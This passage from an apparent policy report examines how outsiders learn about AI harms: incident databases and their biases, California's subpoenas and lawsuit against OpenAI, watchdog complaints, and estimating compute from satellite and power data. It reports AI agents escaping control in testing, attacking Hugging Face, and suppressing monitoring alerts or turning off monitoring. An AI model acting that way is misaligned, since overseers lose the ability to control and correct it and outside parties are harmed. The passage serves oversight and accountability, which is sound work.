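Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter an incident database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and report it. The report must then reach the database and be judged within its scope. If 60% of the incidents reaching each filter passed it, fewer than 5% would pass all six. A shocking chatbot answer to an American user has a good chance of being included, but a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English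 has very little.

The counts in these databases also depend on who submits reports. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, 123 named contributors had made 84% of all submissions to the AI Incident Database. Atherton's summer batch contains a cluster from Kosovo because he chose to search the local press there, and he warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

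An older version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classified only 2% of recorded incidents as happening before deployment. Models probably do less harm to the public before release, but outsiders also see far less of what they do during that time. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that incident databases contain only what somebody has published or volunteered. They are useful for studying scams, deepfakes and robotaxi accidents, but nearly useless for studying models that developers use only internally.

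*Scheming in the wild* (2026) proposes searching openly available material directly for signs of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. The paper argues that databases favour newsworthy stories and can take months to add a report. A direct search could be faster and catch odd behaviour that no journalist would cover. It would still mostly find behaviour in models that the public can use.

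### Subpoenas and California's lawsuit

Prosecutors can demand records that a company would rather keep private. In April 2026, Florida's attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI over a gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT before a mass shooting (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*). After the Hugging Face intrusion, 15 states jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California Attorney General Rob Bonta, who was already investigating the company, served it with a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

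On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. In his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, broke its own policies and misled the public about its safeguards. He also alleges that the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

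If both numbers are right and count the same kind of event, the public had not heard about roughly two-thirds of these incidents. But the complaint is one side's account, and "lost control" could describe anything between a brief connection to a forbidden website and the attack on Hugging Face. Readers can't tell which, because OpenAI allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, it answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

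In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

California's suit against OpenAI relies on the state's unfair business practices and public nuisance laws. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalty would be $400,000. The company would have more to fear from an order to change how it tests models or to give up profits.

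The case could be most valuable for what it brings to light. In discovery, the stage before a trial, each side can demand documents and written answers from the other and question witnesses under oath. Bonta's lawyers could ask for:

- a description of each of the 80 or more incidents;
- messages between the staff who saw agents communicating in May and those who handled the July security incident;
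- the reasons why on-call staff let a test continue after the alert on 27 June;
- the computing used to train the internal model, which would show whether SB 53 covered it.

They could also find out how OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned this from Hugging Face, but according to OpenAI's published timeline, an internal security alert led staff to discover it.

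The public may see little of what discovery turns up. Judges often let companies keep trade secrets confidential, and a settlement could end the case before a trial. Discovery is also slow. Bonta sued 18 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and on METR's trend the length of task the best agents can complete nearly doubles in that time. Above all, a prosecutor usually has to suspect harm before starting. Nobody would have subpoenaed OpenAI's test logs in June, when the agents were already getting into other people's systems.

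Lawsuits could also make companies more secretive. Part of Bonta's case draws on OpenAI's publications, including its October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. A competitor that published nothing would have given him less evidence to cite. Courts could reduce this problem by reducing penalties for prompt disclosure. Bonta's accusation that OpenAI withheld most of its incidents suggests that he would agree, at least in principle.

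### Watchdogs that read the documents

Outsiders can check without a subpoena whether a company has kept a published promise. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has twice in 2026 accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own framework.

The Midas Project's February complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misbehaviour, such as deception and sabotage, in models with that rating, and the Midas Project said the company did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified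 the meaning in the report released with the model.

An outsider can compare the two texts but can't determine how independently the model could work. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for this and relied on substitutes and its staff's judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks on its own, which is a reasonable ground for doubt but not proof. Bonta's office declined to say whether it was investigating.

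The September complaint is stronger because anyone can check it. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, promising to assess each new model for four dangers and assign each danger a risk tier from one to three. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such tiers. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control, the danger that had just occurred at Hugging Face.

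OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the legal requirements. That reply doesn't explain the missing tiers. OpenAI seems to have broken its framework if it never assigned them, and if it did, it should probably have summarised the results in its transparency reports. It could argue that a model was too small for the law to cover, which outsiders can rarely check. Three violations could cost OpenAI up to $3 million.

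Checking a model's system card against the developer's framework takes little money or time. The Midas Project made its February accusation within about a week of the model's release. But the check works only where a document exists and contains a specific promise. It would be almost impossible to show that a company had broken a promise to "consider appropriate measures", and an internal-only model has no system card to check.

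Researchers can make similar comparisons on a larger scale. *Whose Risks Count?* matches 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to American securities regulators. It leaves out companies that don't file with those regulators, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. A match shows that a company mentioned the relevant type of risk, but not that it described the incident.

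### Estimating a company's computing power

Companies can hardly hide a data centre, even if they keep the models running there secret. The research group Epoch AI uses satellite images and information about power supplies and chip sales to estimate data centres' computing power. For example, the cooling equipment outside a building roughly indicates how much electricity the chips inside can use.

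Suppose the images show enough cooling for 300 megawatts. An Nvidia H100 chip, with its share of the servers, network and cooling, needs about 1.5 kilowatts, so the site could run 200,000 of them. At 4×10¹⁴ operations per second each, the rate used in the earlier estimates, they would perform this many operations in 90 days:

200,000 × (4×10¹⁴) × (7.8×10⁶ seconds) ≈ 6.2×10²⁶

The total is 3.1×10²⁶ if only half of the building contains chips, and 1.2×10²⁷ if all the chips are a newer type that does twice as much work per watt. All these figures exceed the states' 10²⁶ threshold, so an outsider can conclude that the site could train a frontier model within three months. The table shows how differently the company could use the same building, based on the middle estimate.

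| Possible use over 90 days | Operations | Share of the site's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| One model that uses the whole site | 6.2×10²⁶ | 100% |
| One model at the state threshold | 10²⁶ | 16% |
| Ten models at the European threshold | 10²⁶ | 16% |
| 10,000 internal agents, each writing 50 tokens a second | 1.6×10²⁴ | 0.25% |

The last row assumes a model with 200 billion active parameters. Chips are usually less efficient at writing text than at training, but even at a quarter of their training efficiency, the agents would need only 1% of the site. A satellite could not detect whether a company had 10,000 agents doing its AI research, and its images could not show whether the agents were obeying their instructions.

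Chip sales provide a second estimate. If the company spent $9 billion on chips at an assumed $30,000 each, it has 300,000, so a third of them must be at another site or not yet installed. But if it actually paid $45,000 each, it has only the 200,000 estimated to be at this site. Many AI developers also rent their chips, so the owner of a building may not be the company whose models run there.

Power readings could also give some indication of whether a site is training models or serving customers. Customers send fewer requests at night, while a training run continues around the clock, so a site with steady power use is more likely to be training. A company can blur this pattern by running experiments while customers are asleep, which it would want to do anyway to avoid leaving expensive chips idle.

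Estimates of computing capacity based on a site's power supply are better at ruling out large training runs than at confirming them. A company with a single 5-megawatt site would need more than two years to reach 10²⁶ operations there, so regulators could reasonably give it low priority unless it also rents chips elsewhere. The estimates can also draw attention to a company that nobody suspected of building frontier models. Completing a run of 10²⁶ operations in four months would take about 25,000 H100 chips, which need about 38 megawatts. If an unfamiliar company connects a building with that much power demand to the grid, officials have a reason to ask what it is for.
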